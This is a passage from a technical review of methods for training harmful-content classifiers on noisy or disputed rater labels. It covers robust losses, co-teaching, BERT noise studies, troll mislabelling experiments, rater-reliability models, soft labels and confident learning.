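where the developer chooses γ between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss −log u. At γ = 1 it is 1 − u, known as mean absolute error. Each example's push on the model is u^γ times its push under cross-entropy, so labels that the model finds implausible have less influence. In the earlier example of a threat with a score of 99%, the mistaken "harmless" label pushed 99 times as hard as a correct one. At γ = 0.7, the value used in most of the experiments, it pushes four times as hard, and at γ = 1 equally hard.

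Mean absolute error resists uniform noise because its values for the two possible labels add up to 1. Noise at rate r therefore turns a loss of L on clean labels into r + (1 − 2r)L, just as it does with error rates, and the same model minimises both losses. But networks train badly with this loss. On clean photographs from 100 classes, mean absolute error reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. The value 0.7 is a compromise between resisting noise and learning at a reasonable speed.

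On the ten-class photographs with 40% uniform noise, Zhang and Sabuncu's method raised accuracy from 81.9% to 87.1%. When they instead swapped labels between similar classes at the same rate, for example by labelling cats as dogs, the method lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 76.7%. They suspect that the network became confident in the wrong labels because the swapped classes looked alike. A variant that ignores any example with u below 0.5 reached 82.3%. They think the method works when the model's outputs can separate right labels from wrong ones.

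Suppose raters label some type of content "harmful" with probability q. A flexible model trained on unlimited data with this loss ends up with odds of (q/(1 − q)) raised to the power 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.7, a q of 0.74 becomes a score of 0.97, which is overconfident but on the correct side of ½. A q of 0.40, as for the coded insults, becomes 0.21, so the loss makes the classifier more confident in the raters' mistake. New variants continue to appear, such as *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026).

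### Label smoothing

Label smoothing keeps the same loss function but makes the targets less extreme. Each class gets the target (1 − α)y + α/L, where y is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others, L is the number of classes and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With two classes and α = 0.2, an example labelled "harmful" gets a target of 0.9 for that class. Raising the score above 0.9 then increases the loss, so training pushes the model less towards memorising individual labels.

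Averaged over many labels, the smoothed target for a type of content is (1 − α)q + α/2, the same as extra uniform noise at rate α/2 would produce. Smoothing therefore moves scores towards ½ but never across it, so coded insults stay on the wrong side of ½. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) cites a 2020 study that found smoothing counteracts label noise, and a 2021 study that found it flattens the model's probabilities too much when noise is high. Theory offers little guidance on whether to use smoothing. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) says theorists have hardly explained why it helps, beyond the general idea that it is conservative.

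### Co-teaching

In co-teaching, two networks train side by side on the same small batches of data. Each selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network updates only on those. At first the networks use the whole batch. Over the first ten passes through the data, the share they use falls to one minus the noise rate, so with 20% noise they end up ignoring a fifth of every batch. A single network that chose its own examples would keep reinforcing its early mistakes, but two networks with different random starting points make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

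The method assumes that examples with low loss are labelled correctly, and that the developer knows roughly how many labels are wrong. Han and colleagues tested the second assumption on handwritten digits, with 45% of labels changed to a neighbouring class. Accuracy was 87.6% when they dropped a share of examples equal to the true noise rate, 66.7% when they dropped half as many, and 69.5% when they dropped one and a half times as many.

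With 50% uniform noise on the ten-class photographs, co-teaching raised accuracy from the ordinary network's 48.9% to 74.0%. These figures are averages over the last ten of 200 passes, long after the ordinary network had memorised its wrong labels. Its accuracy had been much higher earlier in training, so the comparison doesn't show how much co-teaching improves on early stopping.

Sample selection is also harder when harmful content is rare. In the earlier example with 5% harmful content and 5% random noise, 950 of 10,000 examples are labelled "harmful", and half of those labels are right. A network that has not yet learned to recognise harm scores nearly everything as harmless, so its highest losses are on those 950 examples. Dropping the 5% of examples with the highest losses at that point would remove 500 of them, almost regardless of whether their labels were correct.

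### BERT with random and patterned errors

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, tested several of these methods on BERT, an early pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, using topic and sentiment data rather than safety data. They replaced correct labels at random in 108,000 English news articles and about 21,000 film reviews. They also used two small sets of news headlines, in the African languages Hausa and Yorùbá, that had been labelled once by people and once by keyword rules. One rule, for example, assigned headlines to "Africa" using a list of African countries and capitals. The rules mislabelled 50% of the Hausa training headlines and 33% of the Yorùbá ones, and their errors depended on the words in the headline.

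The setup favoured the noise-handling methods. The researchers gave one version of loss correction the true noise matrix, and gave co-teaching the true noise rate. All four methods also used early stopping on noisy held-out labels. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test labels.

| Training | News, 70% uniform noise | Film reviews, 40% uniform noise | Yorùbá, 33% keyword errors | Hausa, 50% keyword errors |
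|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 94.4 | 94.0 | 74.5 | 83.6 |
| Noisy labels, no early stopping | 43.8 | 65.1 | 63.9 | 47.0 |
| Noisy labels, early stopping | 85.5 | 85.9 | 64.7 | 47.0 |
| True noise matrix | 83.9 | 87.1 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| Learned noise matrix | 84.8 | 85.9 | 61.3 | 35.4 |
| Co-teaching | 84.7 | 89.4 | 61.4 | 31.7 |
| Label smoothing | 86.6 | 87.2 | 65.4 | 46.4 |

With early stopping, 70% uniform noise lowered BERT's score by only about 9 points on the news articles. The keyword errors in Hausa lowered it by 37 points, although the fall is given as up to 35% in the paper's text. Most of the robustness to random errors comes from early stopping, which raised the score by 42 points on the news articles and 21 on the film reviews. It didn't raise the score in Hausa, as one would expect if the network learns the keyword rules from the start.

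The other methods added little to early stopping. Under random errors, the largest gain was just under 4 points. It came from using the true matrix on news articles when 45% of each class's labels were moved to one other class. Under keyword errors, the largest gain was below 1.5 points, in Yorùbá. In Hausa, every method did worse than early stopping alone, some slightly and some by a lot. No method was best in every setting, so a developer would have to guess which one to use.

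To find out why, Zhu and colleagues recorded the loss on every training example when training stopped and checked how well it separated wrong labels from right ones. For the news articles with 70% uniform noise, the AUC was above 0.9 without any noise-handling. For the keyword errors it was much lower, and none of the noise-handling methods raised it. A keyword rule is easy to learn, so BERT fitted the wrong labels about as fast as the right ones.

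The Hausa and English news datasets differ in more than the type of label error. The Hausa set has only 2,045 training headlines, and the researchers used a multilingual version of BERT for it. Its small size can't fully explain the result, since clean labels on the same headlines gave 83.6%. But noise of any kind does more harm in a small dataset, and the study didn't test random errors on the Hausa headlines. The Hausa errors are also unusually severe. For the label "Nigeria", wrong labels outnumber right ones, so even a noise matrix with the true rates gives little information about an individual headline.

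### Ensembles, cleaning and human errors

A follow-up by Agro and Aldarmaki (2023), *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, reports somewhat more encouraging results on the same Hausa and Yorùbá data. It tests ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, and CETA, which trains two classifiers on a shared network and uses only the examples on which both agree. CETA raised accuracy from 47.0% to 49.3% in Hausa and from 64.7% to 68.1% in Yorùbá. An ensemble of BERT, co-teaching and CETA gained 1.3 points in Hausa and 3.1 in Yorùbá. Averaging copies of BERT trained on different random subsets gained 0.2 and 2.9.

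These gains may partly come from the set-up. The baseline scores match Zhu and colleagues' tables to the second decimal place, including the spread between runs, so Agro and Aldarmaki probably took them from there. Their own BERT scored 1.8 points higher than Zhu and colleagues' BERT when both were trained on clean Yorùbá labels. Co-teaching in Hausa scored 48.1% in their study and 31.7% in the earlier one, so settings can matter more than the choice of method.

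The paper's results don't show that noise cleaning helped on these two datasets, although its introduction lists it among the methods that did. The procedure trains BERT on part of the data, measures the loss on the rest, and deletes examples with a high loss. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points in Hausa and fell by 2.6 in Yorùbá. The procedure deleted correctly and incorrectly labelled examples alike, so the noise rate fell only from 50% to 47% in Hausa and from 33% to 31% in Yorùbá.

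Agro and Aldarmaki also simulated human errors, which are closer to what raters of safety data produce. They took two English datasets that several people had labelled and replaced some reference labels with labels that other people had given. One task was to mark the parts of speech in tweets, and the other was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the tweets, 10% of such errors cut accuracy from 91.0% to 82.1%, about the same loss in points as 70% random errors had caused on news articles, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. No method gained as much as a point on either dataset at any noise rate from 10% to 30%, and CETA was always slightly worse than plain BERT. They suspect that many of these "errors" are genuine ambiguities, which could affect the test labels as well.

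### Newer language models

BERT is small and old by current standards, but later models also lose accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports tests on GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, three text-generating models released between 2019 and 2024. The researchers fine-tuned each model to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, with some labels flipped at random. With 20% of labels flipped, all three stayed above 90% accuracy. With 40% flipped, GPT-2 fell from 91.3% to 75.5%, Qwen2 from 94.4% to 57.7% and Llama-2 from 94.1% to 85.1%. At the same noise rate, BERT reached 65.1% on film reviews without early stopping and 85.9% with it.

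The study also casts some doubt on low-rank adapters as a form of regularisation. Many developers fine-tune large models with these adapters, which train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones fixed. Kim, Kim and Lee found in 2024 that this and similar methods resist label noise better than full fine-tuning, and attributed this to their limited capacity for memorising. But in the 2026 study, GPT-2 trained using adapters with 40% of labels flipped reached 73.9% accuracy, slightly below the 75.5% from full fine-tuning.

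Differences of a few points may mean little here, since Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with clean ones. More importantly, the study includes no patterned errors, noise-handling methods or safety data. It confirms that heavy random noise can still damage newer models, but it is no reason to revise the conclusions from the BERT experiments.

### Training safety classifiers with few labels

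Semi-supervised learning avoids some label noise by using fewer labels, combining a small labelled set with a large amount of unlabelled content. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea, 2025) applies it to classifiers of harmful prompts and harmful answers, starting from a pretrained model with about 180 million parameters. In the basic method, the model predicts a label for a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled prompt. If the model is confident enough, its prediction becomes the training label for a more heavily altered copy. In the most elaborate version, three output layers supply these labels for one another, somewhat as in co-teaching.

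Translating prompts into another language and back often lost the harmful intent or changed the text too little. The researchers therefore asked language models to replace the suspicious phrases with others that kept the intent. With 2,000 labelled prompts from the WildGuard dataset, this raised F1 on harmful prompts from 0.828 to 0.856, compared with 0.870 for ordinary training on all 77,013 labels. With 200 labels, F1 rose from 0.748 to 0.795. For harmful answers, the same method with 2,000 labels raised F1 from 0.689 to 0.704, compared with 0.721 with all 34,038 labels.

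Dinută and colleagues drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they tested the effect of having fewer labels, not cleaner ones. Their results therefore don't show whether labelling 2,000 prompts very carefully is better than labelling 77,000 cheaply. The gains also did not carry over to OpenAI's moderation dataset, where F1 fell from 0.659 to 0.585 with 2,000 labels. If coded insults are wrongly labelled harmless in the small set, a confident model will give the same wrong label to coded insults throughout the unlabelled data.

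### Users who mislabel on purpose

SafetyMix tests the effect of wrong labels on safety data more directly. Ju, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) to study chatbots that learn from user feedback, some of it malicious. They divided messages with known safety labels among simulated users, about ten messages each, and made half of the users "trolls" who mislabel in various ways. They then trained a classifier with 128 million parameters on only 200 messages. The table gives its percentage error rate on 1,000 test messages with clean labels, weighting safe and unsafe messages equally.

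| Behaviour of the trolls | Ordinary training | Remove suspect examples | Remove suspect users and examples | Remove all troll errors (ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Flip 80% of labels | 31 | 19 | 12 | 8 |
| Label at random 80% of the time | 16 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Mark everything safe | 21 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Send only hard unsafe messages, marked safe | 21 | 31 | 28 | 5 |

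To find suspect examples, the researchers trained models on part of the data and compared their predictions with the labels on the rest. The method in the fourth column first rejects everything from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, then removes the remaining suspect examples. Against trolls who flip 80% of labels, it cut the error from 31% to 12%. With soft bootstrapping, which mixes each label with the model's own prediction, the error was 24%. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this mixing of labels and predictions label refurbishment.

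It makes sense that knowing the user helps so much. These trolls produce 40% noise overall, and by the rule from the previous section, 200 labels with that much noise are worth about 8 clean ones if the trolls can't be identified. Someone who could identify them would have 100 clean labels from the other users. Real trolls may be harder to identify, but Ju and colleagues found a similar advantage in 527 messages from members of the public to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Judging each message together with the same user's other messages identified bad ones more accurately than judging it alone.

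The trolls in the last row of the table are the closest to the coded insults. They send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and mark all of them safe. No method beat ordinary training. Removing suspect examples raised the error from 21% to 31%, and only 29% of the removed examples came from the trolls. Ju and colleagues think this is partly because the training data contain no correctly labelled messages of the same difficult kind, so the model has no examples that contradict the trolls' labels.

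## Learning from each rater's vote instead of the majority label

In the troll experiments, knowing who had supplied each label made the bad labels much easier to find. Teams that hire raters normally have this information, because several people vote on each item, but most train on the majority label alone. That label doesn't distinguish a unanimous vote from a two-to-one vote, or show who voted which way.

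Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority voting can also produce inconsistent labels even when each rater is consistent. Suppose two posts contain the same insult, but a different group of raters judges each post. If most of the first group object to the insult and most of the second group don't, the posts get opposite labels, even though every rater judged consistently.

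Developers can use the discarded votes by estimating how reliable each rater is and weighting the votes accordingly, training a model to predict each rater's votes separately, or using the share of "harmful" votes as a soft label.

### Weighting votes by reliability

The oldest of these methods comes from medicine, where several doctors may record the same patient's history differently and nobody can check who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. For safety labels, the procedure runs as follows:

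1. Take the share of "harmful" votes on each item as a first estimate of the probability that it is harmful.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and calculate how common harmful content is and how often each rater flags harmful and harmless items.
3. Use those rates to recalculate each item's probability with Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example of how learning from each rater's vote can overturn the majority label. The example is about word meanings, but the same numbers apply to a dataset in which 20% of items are harmful.

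| Rater | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Vote on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| B | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| C | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

Multiply the share of each class by the probability that each rater would vote as they did:

Harmful: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

Harmless: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the item is harmful is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 0.11, even though raters voted two to one that it was. The probability is low partly because harmful content is rare, but it would still be only 0.34 if half of all items were harmful.

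*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) gives a formula for how much each rater's vote counts. If a rater misses a share a of harmful texts and wrongly flags a share b of harmless ones, the weight is ln((1 − a)/a) + ln((1 − b)/b). This gives 1.50 for A, 1.47 for B and 3.58 for C, so C outweighs the other two combined. A rater who flags 90% of texts regardless of content gets a weight of zero. The method also trains the classifier inside the loop, using its score for each text in place of the overall share of harmful content, so the classifier and the estimates of the raters' error rates improve together.

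Because the method estimates misses and false flags separately, it can sometimes correctly label content that most raters get wrong. Suppose 30% of a dataset is harmful, and raters miss 15% of harmful items overall but wrongly flag only 2% of harmless ones. A post flagged by two of five raters then has a 74% probability of being harmful, because two people rarely flag the same harmless post by mistake. In the earlier example, each rater missed 56% of the harmful coded insults and flagged 44%. With five raters, about 73% of those posts would get at least two flags, but only 39% would get the three needed for a majority. A classifier trained on the weighted labels would therefore learn to flag coded insults, while one trained on majority labels would learn to leave them up. This depends on the raters making their errors independently and on some of them recognising the insult.

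### How votes reveal reliability, and when they mislead

It may seem odd that anyone can work out who is reliable from the votes alone. The reason is easiest to see in FlyingSquid, a newer method that Shin and Schoenauer Sebag (2022), in *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, describe and test. Let s be the share of items a rater gets right minus the share they get wrong, so s is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Let c be how often two raters agree minus how often they disagree. If they err independently, and equally often on harmful and harmless items, c is the product of their two values of s. With three raters,

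s(A) = √( c(A,B) × c(A,C) / c(B,C) )

Suppose A agrees with B on 66% of items and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 54%. The values of c are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, so s(A) = 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for B and 60% for C.

Now suppose B and C have misread the policy in the same way and always vote alike. Both are right 70% of the time, and A is still right 90% of the time. A agrees with each of them on 66% of items. The formula therefore estimates that B and C are always right and that A is right only 66% of the time. If the votes were weighted by these estimates, A's vote would never change the result, even though A is the most accurate rater.

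If A also shared the misreading, no calculation on the votes could detect it. Raykar and colleagues' model assumes that each rater's error rates stay the same across all content, but they admit that real raters' labels are correlated and that radiologists can be better at finding some kinds of tumour than others.

### A separate prediction for each rater

Davani and colleagues train a model to predict how each rater would vote, rather than a single true label. Their "multi-task" version uses one BERT network for all raters and a separate output layer for each, trained only on that rater's labels. The classifier's decision is the majority of the predicted votes.

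The test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with 18 raters in all and about three votes per post. F1 against the majority labels was 0.573 for ordinary training and 0.595 for the multi-task model. Training a separate network for each rater took 158 minutes instead of 22 and gave an F1 of only 0.535, presumably because each network had too few examples. The multi-task gain may partly reflect a different threshold, since precision rose from 0.50 to 0.59 while recall fell from 0.69 to 0.60. Raising the ordinary model's threshold might have had a similar effect.

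On a second dataset, of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, the multi-task model beat ordinary training on only two of six emotions. After the researchers removed raters with fewer than about 1,000 labels, it did so on four, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. To address the shortage of labels per rater, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree, and it reports better results than either majority voting or modelling each person separately.

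### Twitter's comparison on marginally abusive posts

Shin and Schoenauer Sebag compared these methods on a much larger scale. Their classifier was meant to detect "marginally abusive" tweets, which Twitter might, for example, stop recommending to people who don't follow the author. The training data had about 380,000 tweets from early 2022 and 1.9 million votes, typically five per tweet. Raters marked 9.3% of the training tweets as abusive, but 2.5% of the randomly sampled test tweets.

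The table shows averages over three runs. PR AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and random scores would get about 0.025 on this test set. Snorkel is another method that estimates raters' accuracies. The "multi-label" model is a simpler version of the multi-task model, with a single output layer that gives a score for each rater.

| Method | AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.982 | 0.689 |
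| Dawid–Skene | 0.979 | 0.689 |
| Snorkel | 0.980 | 0.675 |
| FlyingSquid | 0.980 | 0.658 |
| Multi-label | 0.984 | 0.683 |
| Multi-task | 0.985 | 0.683 |

No method had a significantly higher PR AUC than majority vote, and Snorkel and FlyingSquid were significantly worse. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag suggest that errors in estimating the raters' accuracy may outweigh the benefit of using it. The models that predict each rater's vote looked better than majority vote before the training settings were tuned but no longer did afterwards, apparently because they overfitted the validation data.

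The study aimed for data efficiency, meaning better performance from the same number of labels. But the Twitter dataset had so many labels that majority vote gave similar results with only 80% of the training data, which left little room for improvement from using the votes differently. The gains might be larger for a team with few labels, though the researchers didn't test this. The test labels were also majority votes, so correcting a mistaken majority would have lowered a method's score.

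Two simpler changes, leaving out the less active raters and using soft labels, had small effects. No method did best with all 248 raters. Majority vote and Dawid–Skene did best with the 200 most active, who had supplied nearly all the data. Soft labels raised PR AUC from 0.649 to 0.665 for Snorkel, but the gain for majority vote, from 0.681 to 0.683, was smaller than the usual variation between runs.

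In an experiment in the paper's appendix, the researchers applied the reliability-weighting methods to the multi-label model's predictions instead of to human votes. The best of these methods reached a PR AUC of 0.46, compared with 0.70 for a plain vote. The researchers think the methods did worse because the predictions for all the raters come from one network and are highly correlated.

### Soft labels with learned weights

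An ordinary soft label gives every rater the same weight. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second network to choose the weights for each text, so it could give more weight to one rater on threats and to another on fraud. The method requires some clean labels, and the study used 1,000.

Let θ stand for the classifier's weights and w for those of the second network. L is the cross-entropy loss on the soft labels, and R is the loss on the clean examples. Each round of training has three steps:

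1. Try one training step on the current soft labels without keeping it: θ′ = θ − μ∇L(θ; w).
2. Measure R for this trial classifier, and change the second network to reduce it: w ← w − α∇R(θ′).
3. Recalculate the soft labels and take the real training step: θ ← θ − μ∇L(θ; w).

The outer level of this optimisation chooses the vote weights, and the inner level trains the classifier. R is the classifier's loss on the group of clean examples where its loss is highest. Each group combines a topic with a true label. Using the worst group's loss discourages the classifier from learning shortcuts, such as labelling any answer non-toxic if it contains "I cannot", a phrase that appeared in 82% of the non-toxic chatbot answers in the study's data.

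The researchers used a security company's data, which included 6,941 questions to sort into 15 categories and 28,194 chatbot answers to mark as toxic or not. Three people and three language models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2) had labelled each item. The table shows the average accuracy across groups and the accuracy for the worst group, both as percentages.

| Training | Answers, average | Answers, worst group | Questions, average | Questions, worst group |
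|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.2 | 59.6 | 73.8 | 66.6 |
| Snorkel | 80.5 | 64.9 | 68.7 | 47.5 |
| One model per rater | 81.1 | 57.9 | 70.7 | 56.6 |
| Soft labels, equal weights | 85.5 | 62.6 | 74.8 | 67.7 |
| 1,000 clean labels only | 85.0 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 54.1 |
| Soft labels, learned weights | 89.8 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 69.4 |

On the answers, training on 1,000 clean labels alone beat training on the majority of six votes for 28,194 items by nearly six points. The new method's lead of more than ten points over majority vote therefore can't all come from weighting the votes better. On the questions, clean labels alone did much worse, which is unsurprising with an average of only 67 examples per category.

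The votes clearly help, since the full method beats training on the clean labels alone by 4.8 points on answers and 13.1 on questions. But the study doesn't include a model trained on both equal-weight soft labels and the clean examples, so it is hard to tell how much the learned weights contribute. The method also roughly doubles training time.

Equal-weight soft labels need no clean data, and they beat majority vote by six points on the answers, a much larger gain than at Twitter. One possible reason is that six votes can split three to three, which makes the majority label arbitrary, while a soft label of 0.5 is still accurate.

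### Learning expertise during fine-tuning

Most of the methods so far need several votes on each item. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, describe one that can work with a single vote per item, as long as the dataset records who cast it. REALM gives each rater an expertise value β between 0 and 1, and learns these values while fine-tuning a language model. If the model gives a label probability P and there are K classes, REALM predicts that the rater will choose that label with probability

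βP + (1 − β)/K

With two classes, this is the earlier formula for uniform noise, r + (1 − 2r)P, with a separate noise rate r = (1 − β)/2 for each rater. If a rater's β is 0.2, the predicted probability stays between 0.4 and 0.6, so the model can gain little by memorising that rater's labels. A rater whose labels fit what the model has learned from the other raters gets a higher β and has more influence.

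Two of the tasks concern safety, and both use comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In WikiAttack, the model classifies each comment as a personal attack or not, and in WikiToxicity, as toxic, neutral or healthy. The table shows percentage accuracy for Flan-T5-base, a language model with 250 million parameters.

| Training | WikiAttack | WikiToxicity |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per item, ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.7 |
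| One vote per item, REALM | 92.4 | 67.8 |
| All votes, ordinary training | 84.6 | 70.8 |
| All votes, majority | 84.9 | 66.6 |
| All votes, Dawid–Skene | 91.6 | 69.9 |
| All votes, REALM | 93.5 | 73.1 |
| Reference labels | 96.3 | 74.4 |

The setup favours methods that tell good raters from bad ones. For each task, Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the 150 raters who agreed most often with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least, out of more than 4,000. A company that already screens its raters would have much less to gain. In the researchers' own control, where 82 trained raters of similar quality had labelled emotions in Reddit comments, REALM's results were within half a point of the best alternative's. The Twitter raters were presumably also more alike than the WikiAttack raters, which may explain why Dawid–Skene gained nearly seven points over majority vote on WikiAttack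 and nothing on the Twitter data.

REALM's other tasks are film-review sentiment and general question answering with simulated errors. REALM has two limitations that matter for safety classifiers. It gives each rater one β for all content, so it can't represent someone who recognises threats but misses slang. It also estimates expertise poorly when there are only two classes. On one two-choice benchmark, it gave a rater who was right 90% of the time a β of just 0.28.

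### Disagreement as error or as information

REALM and Dawid–Skene treat a vote against the consensus as evidence of a mistake. Davani and colleagues argue that on subjects such as hate speech, disagreement often reflects different values or experience. They cite a 2016 study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what counts as hate speech. Activists would be a small minority on an ordinary crowdwork site, so a majority vote would discard their view and a reliability estimate might mark them as poor raters. A model that predicts each rater's vote could keep both views, and a platform could use it to apply different standards in different countries without training a new model for each.

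Some evidence suggests that these disagreements aren't just carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset in which raters labelled 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Where raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive", those who chose different labels highlighted much the same words, with about as much overlap as those who chose the same label. They had apparently noticed the same thing but disagreed about whether it was hate speech. With three raters per post, though, the researchers couldn't tell whether any particular dissenting vote was a considered judgement or a mistake.

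Keeping individual votes has so far done little for accuracy. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT on majority labels, on soft labels and with a separate output for each rater, and all three versions were about 69% accurate. On posts where raters disagreed, accuracy was 58% with majority or soft labels and 55% with separate outputs. The majority label on such a post often depends on which three people voted, so no model could predict it very well. The main benefit was less overconfidence. When the models confused hateful and offensive posts, their average confidence was 0.71 with majority labels, 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with separate outputs.

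*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) found much the same in 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, which three native speakers of each dialect had checked for sexism. Average F1 on the separate dialects was between 0.751 and 0.755 for all three kinds of training. Soft labels generally brought predictions closer to the raters' vote shares on contested comments, but moved them further away on unanimous ones.

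The Arabic study weakens one practical argument for modelling disagreement, which is that a platform could send contested posts to human moderators. Its best model picked out contested comments with an AUC of only 0.67, compared with about 0.60 for a simple word-count model. Prompting GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer language model, to predict the votes gave an AUC of at most 0.62. However, Davani and colleagues found that their model's predicted votes were more divided when its decision was wrong.

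The other position is to settle the disagreement before training, in the policy and the instructions. A platform eventually has to flag a post or leave it up, and if a model averages predicted votes, that decision depends on which raters were recruited. Muhumuza and colleagues want to change how people label the data, including by adding a graded scale of harm and recruiting raters from the communities that the content targets, with pay and support for exposure to it. Their figures also show that disagreement depends on the choice of categories. In 43% of the test posts on which raters disagreed, every rater chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", so they would all agree that the post breaks a policy that bans both.

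For a safety classifier with a stated policy, settling rater disagreements in the policy itself seems the better default, because the platform's users can then see the rule and object to it. The individual votes are still useful for finding where the policy is unclear. But as Oesterling and colleagues observed, precise wording often means taking a side, and a platform may prefer to let communities set their own standards. A model of individual raters could help with that only if the dataset also records which communities the raters belong to, which HateXplain, for example, does not.

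## Finding and correcting wrong labels, and adding a small clean set

Most of the methods so far leave wrong labels in the dataset and try to limit the damage during training. A team can also look for wrong labels and delete or correct them, which improves the dataset for every later model. Checking every label by hand is expensive. The Civil Comments dataset has about two million online comments with seven labels each, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, paid 1.5 cents for each judgement. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* that ten judgements per label would cost roughly two million dollars. Teams therefore use a model to pick out suspicious labels, but that model was often trained on the same labels.

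### Confident learning step by step

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used method that needs only the labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities, so it works with any kind of model.

The first step is to score every example with a model that has not trained on it. The developer splits the data into four parts, trains on three, scores the fourth, and repeats this until every example has a score. A model that had trained on an example might have memorised its label, and would then predict that label even if it was wrong.

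The second step sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for "harmful" is the average probability of "harmful" among the examples labelled "harmful", and the threshold for "harmless" is calculated the same way. Classifiers tend to give low scores to a rare class, so the threshold might be 0.40 for "harmful" and 0.95 for "harmless". A message labelled "harmless" with a 0.45 probability of being harmful would count as probably harmful, even though the model gives "harmless" a higher probability. If an example reaches both thresholds, it counts towards the class with the higher probability. If it reaches neither, the method leaves it out of the count.

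The third step compares the given labels with the probable ones. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 items:

| | Probably harmful | Probably harmless | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labelled "harmful" | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| 9,000 labelled "harmless" | 80 | 7,920 | 1,000 |

The method assumes that the uncounted items in each row divide in the same proportions as the counted ones. It estimates that 250 of the "harmful" labels and 90 of the "harmless" labels are wrong. By this estimate, raters missed 11% of the 840 harmful items in the dataset and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the 9,160 harmless ones. Loss correction needs these same two error rates.

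The last step is to remove the suspect items and train a new model. By default, the method removes the 280 items counted in the table as probably mislabelled. Another version removes the 250 "harmful" and 90 "harmless" items whose own label has the lowest probability. Training then gives slightly more weight to the class that lost more of its examples to wrong labels, here 1.12 for "harmful" and 1.03 for "harmless". Some teams change the suspect labels instead of deleting the items, which keeps more data but introduces a new error wherever the original label was right.

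Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on the ten-class photographs from earlier sections. With 40% of the labels changed, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 86.7%, compared with 62.9% for co-teaching. With 20% changed, it rose from 78.4% to 91.1%, but with 70% changed, it rose only from 27.0% to 32.4%. They used co-teaching to train on the cleaned photographs, so removing the errors may not explain the whole gain. They also generated the errors at rates that depend only on the true class, as the method assumes.

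### Errors that the model reproduces

When that assumption holds, confident learning can work even if raters miss most of the harmful content. In the earlier example, raters miss 60% of harmful items and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, so no score exceeds 0.40. If half of all items are harmful, the thresholds are 0.38 for "harmful" and 0.84 for "harmless", and the method identifies every harmful item, whatever its label. In effect, the per-class thresholds lower the cut-off without anyone estimating the error rates first.

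The coded insults are harder. Experts would usually call them harmful, but raters do so only 40% of the time. Because raters recognise most other harmful content, the threshold for "harmful" might be 0.80. The model has learned from the raters, so it gives the insults a score of about 0.40. They reach neither threshold, so the default version leaves all their labels unchanged. The version that ranks items by the probability of their own label would put the insults near the top of both lists and remove correct labels along with wrong ones.

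The outcome is worse if raters almost always label some type of harmful content as harmless. The few correct labels then look like mistakes, and deleting them would remove the dataset's only evidence of the error. This is probably why deleting high-loss examples helped so little with the Hausa headlines.

### An audit of toxicity and harmlessness data

Zhu and colleagues searched for wrong labels in five datasets without training a classifier. They treated the seven labels in Civil Comments separately, which made eleven sets of labels. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers, and then compared each text's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours. A comment labelled "non-toxic" is suspicious if most of the comments closest to it are labelled "toxic".

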